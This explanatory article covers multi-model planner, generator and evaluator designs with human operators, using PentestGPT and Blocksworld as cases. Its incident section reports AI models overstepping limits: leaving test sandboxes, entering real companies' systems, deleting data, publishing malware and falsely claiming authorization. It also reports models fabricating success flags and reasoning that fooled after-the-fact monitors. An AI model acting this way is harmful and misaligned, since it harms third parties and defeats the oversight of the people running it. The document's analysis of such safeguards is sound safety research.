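# Dividing planning, instruction writing and evaluation among language models while a human keeps control of action

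## Planner, generator, evaluator and operator: what each one does

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. By itself it can only produce text, so it cannot open a file, issue a refund or restart a machine. Engineers make it into an agent by wrapping it in software that gives it a goal, runs the actions it writes, feeds the results back as new text, and repeats. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reserve the word "agent" for the model and its prompts. They call everything around it the harness, including the control loop, tools, memory and retry logic. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, also count validators and permission boundaries as part of the harness. At these points, a check or a person can intervene before the model's output takes effect.

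Some systems divide a task among several language models. A planner breaks the goal into steps, a generator turns each step into an instruction or a finished piece of work, and an evaluator judges the result. Often a person acts as the operator, who either carries out the actions or must authorize them.

### From chained prompts to planners

The simplest division is a chain, where the output of one model call becomes part of the input to the next. Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) introduced this as "Chaining" in *AI Chains*, at a time when models did poorly if one prompt asked for several things at once. In their example, a single prompt asked for a friendlier version of blunt feedback on a colleague's presentation, with suggestions for every problem. The resulting paragraph was impersonal and left some problems out. The chain used the same model to list the separate problems, then suggest remedies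 for each, then compose the paragraph. Twenty people tried both a chaining interface and an ordinary one, and chaining gave them the better result about 82% of the time. They could also edit the text between steps, so the idea included human intervention from the start.

Wu and her co-authors were inspired by crowdsourcing. In a crowdsourcing workflow named Find-Fix-Verify, some workers marked flaws in a text, others fixed them and others checked the fixes, so people filled the evaluator's role before language models did. *PromptChainer* (2022) then introduced a visual tool for building chains. Its case studies with four designers and developers showed that builders had to debug each prompt separately and then the chain as a whole, which remains a problem in the field.

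In those chains a human set the sequence of steps. By 2023 researchers were letting the model set the sequence too. In *Interactive Task Planning with Language Models*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) separated planning from execution in a robot that mixes milk drinks. GPT-4 read the customer's order and a few sample recipes and wrote a numbered plan, and a second instance of GPT-4 turned each step into calls to the robot's skills, such as grasping a cup. If the customer changed the order halfway, the planner wrote a new plan around the steps already completed. In a small test of ten orders, the robot handled all ten, compared with five for a rival method in which the model wrote program code directly.

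In Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang call a system a workflow when code determines its steps in advance and an agent when the model directs its own process. They also describe a loop in which one model call generates a response and another evaluates it. They advise adding such parts only when they demonstrably improve the outcome.

"Multi-model" can mean using different models in different roles or running one model in separate sessions with separate prompts. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes tests of the first kind, with GPT-4.1 as planner and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as executor and verifier. The drinks robot was of the second kind. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that when all components share one base model, a single session can produce each transcript with the same probability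 as the full workflow, provided each step gets the same prompt, visible context and sampling settings. Separate sessions therefore mainly give the builder control over what each component sees. An evaluator that receives only the finished instruction cannot rely on the planner's justification for it, though it may still share the planner's errors.

### One failed router

Suppose a home router stops working and its owner asks such a system for help. The owner is the operator, the human who uses the system and is responsible for what happens with its output.

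The planner breaks the goal into steps and chooses the next one. Here it might list four steps: restart the router, check the cable, look for an outage at the provider, and call the provider. It chooses the restart first.

The generator turns that step into specific instructions to pull the power plug out of the router, wait thirty seconds, push it back in, and report the colour of the light marked "Internet".

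The evaluator, also called a verifier, judge or critic, compares the instruction with the step and accepts or rejects it. Suppose the generator writes "hold down the reset button with a pin for ten seconds". The evaluator should reject this because the planned step was a restart, and on many routers a reset erases the settings, including the login for the provider. A false pass occurs if the evaluator accepts the wrong instruction and the system counts the step as done. Rejecting the harmless instruction about the plug would be a false rejection, which requires another round of writing.

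The executor is the person or machine that carries out the action. Here it is the owner, who pulls the plug, waits, and reports a red light. The planner then moves on to the cable. When the light later turns green, the evaluator has a second job, because a green light doesn't guarantee a working connection. It can require that a web page load before the system declares the task finished.

None of the three models has direct contact with the router. They rely entirely on the owner's report, so if the owner looked at the wrong light, every later step is based on wrong information. The owner is also an unofficial extra check, and can ask, for example, why a restart needs a pin.

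Planning and execution can fail separately. Clear directions for replacing a cable don't help if the provider has an outage, and a sound plan can fail because someone presses the reset button by mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution alone by giving models the plan. Each model had a list of words with a number beside each, received one word per turn, and had to keep a running total of the numbers. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, answering without written-out reasoning, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

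### Generators that instruct and generators that do the work

The router's generator writes instructions for somebody else, but many generators produce the work itself. In the drinks robot, the second GPT-4 instance wrote function calls that moved the arm. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes Leni, a commercial AI business analyst in which one model edits and saves the spreadsheet that the customer asked for. Papers on such systems tend to call this model the "executor" because it both generates and executes.

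The difference between instructions and finished work matters for safety. An instruction has no effect until someone follows it, so a person who understands the matter can stop at a bad one. But the reader may also misinterpret an instruction, for example when "the small black cable" could describe any of three cables. No one has to carry out finished work, so a wrong formula is already in the spreadsheet when anyone first looks, and a wrong function call has already poured the milk. However, a program can often test finished work in ways it can't test a written instruction about a power plug. Leni, for example, recalculates the saved workbook in separate software and reads the values back.

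### How errors multiply

If the planner chooses the right step 90% of the time, the generator renders that step correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance of getting ten such steps right in a row is then 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%. Ten steps is a realistic number, since *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before intervention.

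Now add an evaluator that rejects 80% of the wrong steps and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 steps:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 729 | 81 | 810 |
| Wrong | 38 | 152 | 190 |
| Total | 767 | 233 | 1,000 |

Of the 767 accepted steps, 38 are wrong, which is 5% instead of 19%. If the generator and planner retry after each rejection until a step passes, ten accepted steps in a row are all correct about 60% of the time. This takes roughly 13 attempts for every ten accepted steps, and about a third of the rejected attempts are correct.

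The same calculation is shorter in odds. Before the check, right steps outnumber wrong ones by 4.26 to 1. The evaluator accepts 90% of right steps and 20% of wrong ones, a ratio of 4.5, so right steps outnumber wrong ones by about 19 to 1 (4.26 × 4.5) among those it accepts. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) uses odds because each further independent check multiplies them again.

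Small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks feasible. Sinha and his co-authors calculate that the success rate falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the chance of getting one step right. The success rate drops below one half at the fourth step when *p* is 81%, at the fourteenth when it is 95%, and at the sixty-ninth when it is 99%.

These calculations assume that the models' errors are independent. Between the planner and the generator, the assumption hardly matters. A step is right 90% of the time if the two always fail on the same steps, and 80% if they never do. Between the generator and the evaluator, it matters a great deal. Suppose the 38 wrong steps that were accepted contain errors this evaluator always misses. A second check by an independent evaluator of equal quality would reduce the error rate among accepted steps to about 1%. A second check by the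 same evaluator would catch none of the 38 and, if its false rejections are random, would reject more good steps, raising the error rate slightly to 5.5%. Han calculates a milder case in which half the answers are right at the outset, each check catches 70% of the errors and accepts every right answer, and verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. Five checks then yield 95.3% correct answers, compared with 99.8% under the independent formula. Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks of the same kind.

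An 80% catch rate may also be too high. Dastidar reported that the spreadsheet checker caught about 20% of failing tasks and that the system then repaired about three quarters of the caught errors, with no damage observed from false alarms. This is a vendor's evaluation of its own product. The rates are per task, so applying them to single steps gives only a rough estimate, which raises the ten-step example from 12% to 17%. Measured false-pass rates vary a lot between systems, and a builder who has not measured them does not know which of these estimates applies.

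Steps also depend on each other. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in a model's history, its later answers got worse, though models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this effect. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that a tool-using agent matched the right result on 25.0% of tasks, against 58.3% for a competing design with the same model. The agent took 4.8 steps on average. If each step had a 90% chance of success, the agent would complete about 60% of tasks without an error. The gap between the two designs is consistent with compounding errors, but the experiment did not isolate them as the cause.

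Wang and colleagues treat the plain multiplication as only a baseline, because an agent can notice an error and undo it. At each step in their illustrative model, a run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run carrying an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run carrying an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive.

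In one study, a language model annotated 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed it. The study included only failed runs, so it could not show successful rescues. Still, an evaluator that only comments is a weak safeguard. It needs the power to stop the step, or someone with that power has to read its comments.

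### How much of the action a person keeps

Human control comes in degrees, and for systems of this kind four are enough to tell most designs apart.

1. The person executes every action. The models produce text, and the owner pulls the plug.
2. The person approves each action. Software with access to the router prepares the restart and waits for a yes.
3. The person approves the plan. The owner reads the four steps, changes or strikes out any of them, and the software carries out the rest.
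4. The person reviews only the result. The owner comes back later to see whether the internet works.

The second degree relies on an approval gate, which blocks a state-changing action until a human authorizes it. A state-changing action, such as restarting a router, refunding a customer or messaging a patient, alters something outside the conversation. Builders often let the system read freely and require approval only for state-changing actions, because a person who has to approve every log lookup will soon stop reading the requests.

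Scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its "operator" is narrower than the word's meaning above, because that user also does the long-term planning. A router owner who carries out a model's plan by hand does not fit the scale neatly, so it helps to ask separately who plans and who acts.

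Each degree of human control catches different errors. In the ten-step chain without an evaluator, a person who spots every planning mistake in advance raises success only from 12% to 35%, because the generator's errors remain. A person who approves each action can catch both planning and generator errors, if they can judge what is on the screen. Carrying out every action offers the same chance but takes the most time, and it protects little when the person follows instructions without understanding them. Reviewing the result takes little effort and may be enough for a draft letter, but it comes too late to prevent router settings from being erased.

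People can also miss faults even when they are well placed to see them. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants missed silent defects because they ran generic checks, yet they were confident. Feng and colleagues list "rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver's role. A disengaged user may approve something unintended, and a misaligned agent could exploit the habit. They also argue that an agent's degree of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a less capable one run alone on a narrow task.

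## PentestGPT: language models plan and write commands, a human tester runs them

A penetration test is a simulated attack on a computer system, which the owner authorizes to find weaknesses before criminals do. The authorization covers only named systems, and a tester who attacks others may be breaking the law.

*PENTESTGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that guides a tester through such an attack. Language models plan the test and write the commands, and the tester runs them and gives the models the output. The tester is in the same position as the router's owner, except that a professional can usually tell a bad instruction from a good one.

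### One cycle of the 2023 design

PentestGPT has three modules, each with its own language-model session. Deng and colleagues modeled this division on human teams, in which a lead tester keeps track of the whole test and assigns individual tasks to colleagues who don't need the overall picture.

The reasoning module plans the test and keeps its plan in a "task tree", an outline with the whole test at the top and small tasks at the bottom. Formally, the tree is a pair (*N*, *A*). *N* is a set of nodes in which every node except the root has exactly one parent, and *A* gives each node its attributes, such as whether the task is finished. The model receives the tree as a numbered, indented list, where an entry like "test the web service (ongoing)" might have "list its pages (to do)" beneath it.

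The module writes a first tree when the tester states the goal. In each later cycle, the tester supplies a result and the module adds it to the tree. The module then compares the new tree with the old one to check that only the lowest-level entries have changed. The check is there because a single operation can settle a small task but should not rearrange the plan, so a change higher up probably means that the model has made something up. If the check fails, the module sends the tree back to the model for correction. Otherwise it lists the open tasks, estimates which is most likely to lead to success, and passes that one on.

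In one example, on a practice machine named Carrier, the tree started with a single open task, to find out more about the services running on it. The result added two tasks, one for the web service and one for the remote-login service. The model rated the web service as more promising and chose it.

The generation module receives the chosen task in a fresh session, so hours of earlier conversation can't interfere with its output. It first expands the task into detailed steps based on the available tools. Then it turns each step into an exact command or, for a graphical program, a description of what to click. Deng and colleagues added the first stage because models that went straight to commands often got them wrong.

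The tester runs the commands. Security tools can print thousands of words, most of them irrelevant, so the parsing module condenses the output before it reaches the reasoning module. The tester has to label each text as their own intention, tool output, raw web content or source code, because the parsing module has different prompts for each. The condensed result starts the next cycle.

### Where evaluation sits

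No module works purely as an evaluator. The reasoning module evaluates its own plan when it ranks the open tasks, and it evaluates results when it marks a task as completed or failed. Only the tester examines a command before it runs.

The check on the tree can catch a model that rewrites the upper part of the plan, but not one that enters a false result at the lowest level. If the output shows that a login failed and the model records it as successful, only a lowest-level entry has changed, so the tree passes and later tasks rely on a login that never succeeded. Deng and colleagues concede that the check may not stop the reasoning module from producing wrong results.

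The tester can intervene through a feature called "active feedback". The system copies the tree into a separate session, where the tester can ask questions about it without affecting the original. Models give a lot of weight to whatever they read last, so a casual question in the main session could distort the plan. If the tester finds a mistake, they can revise the tree by hand or explicitly tell the reasoning module to change it. The 2023 design let the tester correct the plan as well as withhold any action.

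### What the original study found

Before building PentestGPT, Deng and colleagues tested three chatbots: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. These models are long out of date, and the results matter now mainly because they explain the tool's design. The researchers used 13 practice machines from two training platforms and divided them into 182 sub-tasks. Three certified testers independently worked through the machines to validate the division.

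Human experts ran the chatbot's commands exactly as written, even those with obvious errors, and reported the results without comment. They still used some skill of their own when they operated graphical programs, described images in words, and adjusted commands that would have worked in an older version of a tool.

GPT-4 completed 95 of the 182 sub-tasks and 5 of the 13 machines. Bard completed 50 sub-tasks and two machines, and GPT-3.5 completed 42 and one. The researchers then sorted the causes of failure in 195 trials:

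| Cause of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the context of the session | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| Wrote a false command | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Reached a deadlock | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread the output of a scan | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| Could not write a working exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

The counts add up to 285, so some trials must have had more than one cause. Lost context and deadlocks, which are roughly the planner's failures, account for 119 of the 285. False commands and failed exploits, the generator's failures, account for 89, and misreadings for the other 77. A chatbot would lose track of an early finding and pursue the most recent one until nothing was left to try. Experienced testers keep several possibilities in view and move between them, and the task tree was meant to give the model the same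 overview.

With the three modules in place, PentestGPT completed 228.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-3.5 alone and 58.6% more than GPT-4 alone. Part of the first gain seems to come from using a better model. An increase of 228.6% over GPT-3.5's 42 sub-tasks gives 138, which is almost certainly the total for PentestGPT running on GPT-4, since the version running on GPT-3.5 finished only two easy machines. The second comparison is a fairer test of the design because both sides use GPT-4. But it implies that GPT-4 alone completed 87 sub-tasks, not the 95 reported in the earlier experiment. Against 95, the gain would be 45%.

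Deng and colleagues also removed one module at a time. Without the parsing module, performance dropped only slightly. Without the generation module, the tool did little better than GPT-4 alone. Without the reasoning module, which plans and keeps track of the whole test, it completed 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version. This was worse than GPT-4 alone, because the generation module's long instructions cluttered the conversation.

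The full tool, running on GPT-4, solved six of the seven easy machines, two of the four medium ones and neither of the hard ones. The researchers explain that the design organizes the model's knowledge of weaknesses but adds nothing to it. In five attempts at each of ten newer machines from one of the platforms, PentestGPT succeeded 17 times out of 50.

Deng and colleagues kept a human tester to supply expertise and steer, because models invent things and have outdated knowledge, and the check on the tree can't fully prevent errors. A person also had to run the commands, since a chatbot in 2023 could only produce text. Deng and colleagues did not present the tester as a protection against harm, and their stated long-term goal was a fully automated system.

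### The tester as a mere relay, and a successor without one

By 2026 the maintainers of PentestGPT had built an autonomous version. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, September 2026) compared it with the old design.

Researchers ran the 2023 PentestGPT design with Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, on their university's computers. A person ran each command and returned the full output, including any errors, but did not choose actions, correct the model or change the plan, although the design allowed the tester to make corrections.

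The successor ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with no human in the loop. It has two roles, supervisor and executor, both filled by models. The supervisor plans. It reads a summary of the current state and either selects one task or proposes that the test is complete. The executor writes the commands, runs them and returns the result in a fixed format.

A controller, which is an ordinary program with no language model, sits between the supervisor and the executor. It checks the supervisor's choice, releases one task at a time, and examines the executor's evidence before adding it to the record. It accepts an observation only if it is an exact, unbroken excerpt from real output. This check is much stronger than the one on the old task tree, because a model that invented a successful login would have no real output to quote. The model could still draw the wrong conclusion from a real excerpt.

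The two systems attacked the same three practice machines:

| Machine | Old design, Kimi K2.5, human relay | Successor, Claude Opus 4.8, no human |
|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | Solved in 5 of 5 runs | Solved in 3 of 3 runs |
| Bob | 0 of 1 (7 of 14 sub-tasks) | 3 of 3 (all 14 sub-tasks) |
| Tr0ll | 0 of 2 (9 and 7 of 14 sub-tasks) | 3 of 3 (all 14 sub-tasks) |

The successor was also much faster. On Bob, it took 27 minutes on average from start to finish. In the old design, the model's reasoning took 156 minutes, not counting the time the person spent running commands. The human relay was therefore not the main reason the old design was slower.

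Lovelace and colleagues also tested the popular explanation that such agents get stuck because they lose context. Lost context had been the most common cause of failure in 2023, so they gave both systems notes on what the agent had already examined, for the planner to use before choosing the next task. The notes did not improve the outcome in either system.

In the successor, ordinary code wrote the notes. With them, the average number of supervisor decisions on Bob went from 9.3 to 9.0, and the cost stayed at about six dollars a run. On Tr0ll, decisions fell from 9.0 to 6.3, but with three runs in each condition the difference could easily be chance. The supervisor had not repeated any earlier work on Tr0ll even without the notes, so there was no repetition for them to prevent. In the old design, the model had to write the notes itself in an extra call each cycle. The researchers tested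 this only on Metasploitable 2, where the number of cycles didn't change and the reasoning time per cycle rose from 99 to 287 seconds.

At first, both the supervisor and the executor could read the notes. The executor spent some of its limited turns looking things up, and in one run this left it one step short of its goal. The researchers then restricted the notes to the supervisor.

As the researchers acknowledge, these machines were too small to test memory properly, because the successor never forgot anything important. But the failed runs of the old design suggest that its weakness was planning. In all three, the model had found information that pointed to a way forward but did not act on it, and kept trying variations of an approach that had already failed, in one case for about ten cycles. The model did forget information in one run, but that run ended because it misinterpreted a finding.

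The successor, running on Claude Opus 5, had a similar problem on a longer target. In three exploratory runs, the supervisor used all 60 of its allowed decisions without gaining access. Nearly all of its tasks were surveys and tests, and in two of the runs the final record contains no attempt to exploit what it had found. It never repeated an objective, so it had not forgotten its earlier work, but it kept splitting the same areas into smaller tasks.

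A tester who saw the tenth variation of a failed approach could have told the model to try something else, but the experiment's rules did not allow this. The old design therefore had the drawbacks of keeping a human in the loop but did not use the tester's judgement.

The comparison can't show what difference the human made because the model, the harness, the memory and the degree of autonomy all changed at once. Kimi K2.5 ran only in the old harness and Claude only in the new one. Each condition also had between one and five runs, and the models may have seen published solutions to all three machines in training. Lovelace and colleagues propose running several models in one autonomous framework, which would separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. To isolate the human's effect, researchers would have to keep the model and harness fixed and compare runs with no operator,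 with an operator who only relays commands, and with one who may question the plan and refuse a command.

### How much architecture adds once models improve

Other experiments have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the system's design. In February 2026, several of PentestGPT's creators published *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five systems, each with the same set of models. The systems completed between 27% and 39% of 104 web-security tasks with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. PentestGPT went from 27% to 42%. Changing its model therefore made a larger difference (15 percentage points) than the gap between the best and worst designs on GPT-4o (12 points).

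The researchers say that better models shrink the differences between designs by more than half. The best system's relative lead over the worst fell by just under half, from 44% with GPT-4o to 22.5% with GPT-5. In percentage points, the lead fell only from 12 to 9. With GPT-5, four of the five systems converged, each solving seven or eight of the 13 machines from the original study. The fifth, which specializes in a particular kind of corporate network, still solved four.

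Their explanation is that many components made up for weaknesses that models no longer have. PentestGPT condensed tool output because early models could take in so little text. Other systems split the work among specialized agents because early models were bad at following long instructions. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found further evidence for this by comparing 13 specialized systems with two general coding agents given only short prompts. The coding agents scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the specialized systems. Three single-agent designs were among the top six on easy and medium tasks. Dividing the work had one advantage on hard tasks, where most multi-agent systems used less text per model call.

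But new architecture can still add a lot if it addresses a weakness that remains. The February study also introduced PentestGPT v2, a single agent with no human relay, which is a different system from the successor with a supervisor and executor. Its planner estimates how difficult each line of attack is, so that it can drop a hopeless one. It combines four measurements into an index:

difficulty = 0.3 × *H* + 0.3 × (1 − *E*) + 0.2 × *C* + 0.2 × (1 − *S*)

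*H* is the estimated number of remaining steps, scaled from 0 to 1 across the open branches. *E* is the strength of the evidence so far, *C* is the share of the model's context already in use, and *S* is the success rate on this branch. For example, a long branch (*H* = 0.9) with weak evidence (*E* = 0.3), half the context used (*C* = 0.5) and few successes (*S* = 0.2) has an index of 0.27 + 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.74. Above 0.6, the planner gathers more information, and below 0.3, it acts on the information it already has. Between those values, the model chooses which to do. If the index is above 0.8 after three attempts, the planner abandons the branch.

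Deng and colleagues added the components of v2 one by one, using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning:

| Configuration | Web tasks completed | Machines solved (of 13) | Network hosts taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent with direct access to tools | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + structured tool interfaces | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + planner that estimates difficulty | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| + external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

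With the same model, the original PentestGPT completed 53% of the web tasks and solved eight machines, so its three modules no longer gave it an advantage over a plain agent. The new components helped, and the planner and memory mattered most on the network, where an attack takes many steps. Memory may have been more useful there than in the tests by Lovelace and colleagues because the agent had to reuse early findings much later, on other hosts. These results come from the developers' tests of their own system, in which the rival systems used their original tool interfaces.

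The new planner does part of an alert human tester's job by switching branches sooner. The original PentestGPT followed a branch for 12.4 steps on average before switching, while v2 switched after 5.1. The new planner can also give up too early. On the one machine that v2 failed to solve, the way in was through a custom protocol with no public documentation. The planner found the right service, failed three times, and abandoned it. In effect, it rejected a correct plan, because the index can't distinguish a hopeless path from one that needs a new idea.

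### A bottleneck or a safeguard

Much of the research since 2023 has treated the human relay as a limitation to remove. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers and divides the field's history into four phases. PentestGPT belongs to the first. The survey identifies "execution autonomy" as the problem this phase left unsolved, because a person had to run every command and pass back the output. The next generation of systems gave models direct access to tools, so a person no longer had to do this.

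There are good arguments for this view. Skilled testers are scarce, and copying text between two windows doesn't use their skill. A tester doing this can also introduce errors by mislabelling a text or describing a screen badly. Deng and colleagues evaluated PentestGPT v2 with 10,620 runs, which people could not have carried out by hand. If the human only executes, as in the September comparison, I think software could do all of the human's tasks faster.

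 The case for removing such a relay is strong.

Another feature of the old design supports keeping a person: every state-changing action had to go through a human who could refuse it. This step gave PentestGPT an approval gate, though no one had designed it for that purpose. Several incidents in 2026 showed what can happen without such a gate.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described three cases in which Claude models under test had entered real organizations' systems. It judged these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September, Anthropic revised that judgement and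 added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

The four cases comprised seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and no human turns. The models had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Their instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

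Anthropic found two recurring faults, recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning about whether the surroundings were real. Researchers showed each piece of output from Mythos 5's run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

The researchers also replayed parts of the runs with inserted messages, which gives some idea of what a person intervening might have achieved. Without a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Opus 4.7 usually wrote that it was authorized to enter the company's system. When the researchers asked who had authorized it and whether the authorization covered a real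 company, it replied every time that it had no authorization.

A tester who reads each command could ask these questions. The reminder's effect faded, which suggests that asking once at the start would not be enough. However, these were replays with scripted messages, and no person had to notice that something was wrong. Some runs contained around 2,000 actions, enough to turn a tester's approval into the rubber stamping that Feng, McDonald and Zhang warn about. The people who relayed commands in the 2023 experiment would have offered no protection, because they had orders to run even obviously faulty ones.

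Isolation from the internet is another possible safeguard besides a human. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it can't help when a test requires internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorized actions online.

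Automated monitors are another option, and Anthropic reports that its new ones, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. A different set, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led those monitors to classify everything as simulated. This is a reason to show an evaluator the proposed action and its target without the planner's justification.

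A tester can also notice when a system wrongly reports success. Peng and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 specialized systems invented at least one "flag", the secret text that proves a task is solved. Using a stronger model did not eliminate the problem. In a real test, a false report of success could end the work early and leave a weakness undiscovered.

dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, argues that the harness should enforce these protections in code. By the paper's criteria, PentestGPT has no mechanism of its own to verify findings, keep the test within its authorized scope or maintain a tamper-evident record. It leaves all three to the process around it, which in the 2023 design largely meant the tester. Software can take over part of this work, for example with an approval gate like that of the power-grid assistant described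 later. But the code can fail too. The paper tests a harness by the same author that checks a signed list of permitted targets. When its main target was not on the list, the harness began to survey it anyway.

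## Blocksworld: GPT-4 as planner and as judge of its own plans

PentestGPT left most of the judging to its human tester. In 2023 many researchers hoped that a language model could do this job, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati tested the idea in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), where GPT-4 both wrote plans for a block-stacking puzzle and judged them. No operator carried out the plans. The plan was the final output, so the planner also did the generator's job.

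### A puzzle whose answers a program can check

Blocksworld consists of lettered blocks on a table and a hand that can hold one block. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block, or unstack it. Each move has preconditions. To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it.

Suppose block A is on block B and the goal is to have B on A. A valid plan is to unstack A, put it down, pick up B and stack it on A. A plan that begins by picking up B is invalid, because A is still on top of it.

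The rules are complete and nothing happens by chance, so a program can check any such plan exactly. The researchers used a validator named VAL, which simulates the plan. It checks the preconditions of each move, updates the arrangement of the blocks, and compares the final arrangement with the goal. This takes one pass through the plan, no matter how hard the plan was to find.

Researchers can use VAL to count a judge's errors without relying on anyone's opinion. Few practical tasks allow this. For example, no program can determine from a written plan whether a router will reconnect.

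### What GPT-4 approved

Valmeekam and his co-authors generated 100 random problems. As planner, GPT-4 received the rules, one solved example and the problem. As judge, it received a separate prompt with the rules, the problem and the proposed plan, and had to decide whether the plan was valid and explain any fault. The planner then used the criticism to write a new plan. The loop ended when the judge approved a plan or after 15 rounds. In a second version, VAL judged the plans.

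| Arrangement | Problems with a valid final plan (of 100) | Average plans per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 plans once | 40 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 plans and GPT-4 judges | 55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-4 plans and VAL judges | 88 | 4.18 |

With VAL as judge, the system still failed on 12 problems, but it approved no invalid plan, so a user would have known about every failure. With GPT-4 as judge, most failures looked like successes. These were its verdicts on the final plans:

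| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| Invalid | 38 | 7 | 45 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

Of the 92 plans that GPT-4 accepted, 38 (about 41%) were invalid. Without its final verdict, 45% of the plans would have been invalid, so the verdict removed few invalid plans. The loop did better than a single attempt, since 60% of GPT-4's first plans were invalid, but Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the extra attempts may account for some of this gain.

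The judge passed 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, which suggests that it missed 84% of invalid plans. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026), a review of how systems can use unreliable models, adopts 84% as the judge's false-acceptance rate, while noting that the figure comes from the end of the loop. I think this figure overstates how often the judge was wrong. The loop stops at the first acceptance, so the judge had accepted nearly every final plan. At 3.48 plans per problem, the judge saw about 348 plans and rejected about 256. The study reports whether a rejected plan was valid only for the eight that were final. If the other 248 were all invalid, the judge passed 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13%. The true rate could be anywhere between 13% and 84%.

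Even a 13% chance of passing an invalid plan would be a serious problem in a loop, because the judge can make a new mistake in every round. If a planner can't solve a problem and submits 15 invalid plans in a row, the judge will pass at least one of them 88% of the time, assuming independent errors. The share of accepted plans that are invalid is therefore more useful to an operator than the error rate per verdict.

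Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the detail of VAL's feedback to the planner, using 50 problems for each kind of feedback. With only "valid" or "invalid", the loop solved 37. It solved 43 whether the feedback also included the first error or all the errors. They conclude that the extra detail made little difference. The six-problem gap might be real, but most of the improvement over a single attempt came from reliable feedback on whether a plan was valid.

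### Why the second role added so little

Using separate prompts to write and judge a plan doesn't make the errors independent. If GPT-4 misidentifies which block is on top when it writes a plan, it may make the same mistake when it judges the plan and accept the faulty move.

VAL can also be wrong, but for different reasons, such as someone leaving a precondition out of the rules. It calculates the position of every block from the rules, so a planner's mistake in tracking the blocks doesn't affect its result. As Samani and Atkeson explain, a robot that executes only the plans VAL approves will execute only valid plans, no matter how often GPT-4 writes invalid ones. A bad planner then wastes time and leaves problems unsolved, but it doesn't cause a wrong action.

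### LLM-Modulo: models propose and critics decide

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general design in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argued that language models can neither plan nor verify plans by themselves, but are good at suggesting candidate plans.

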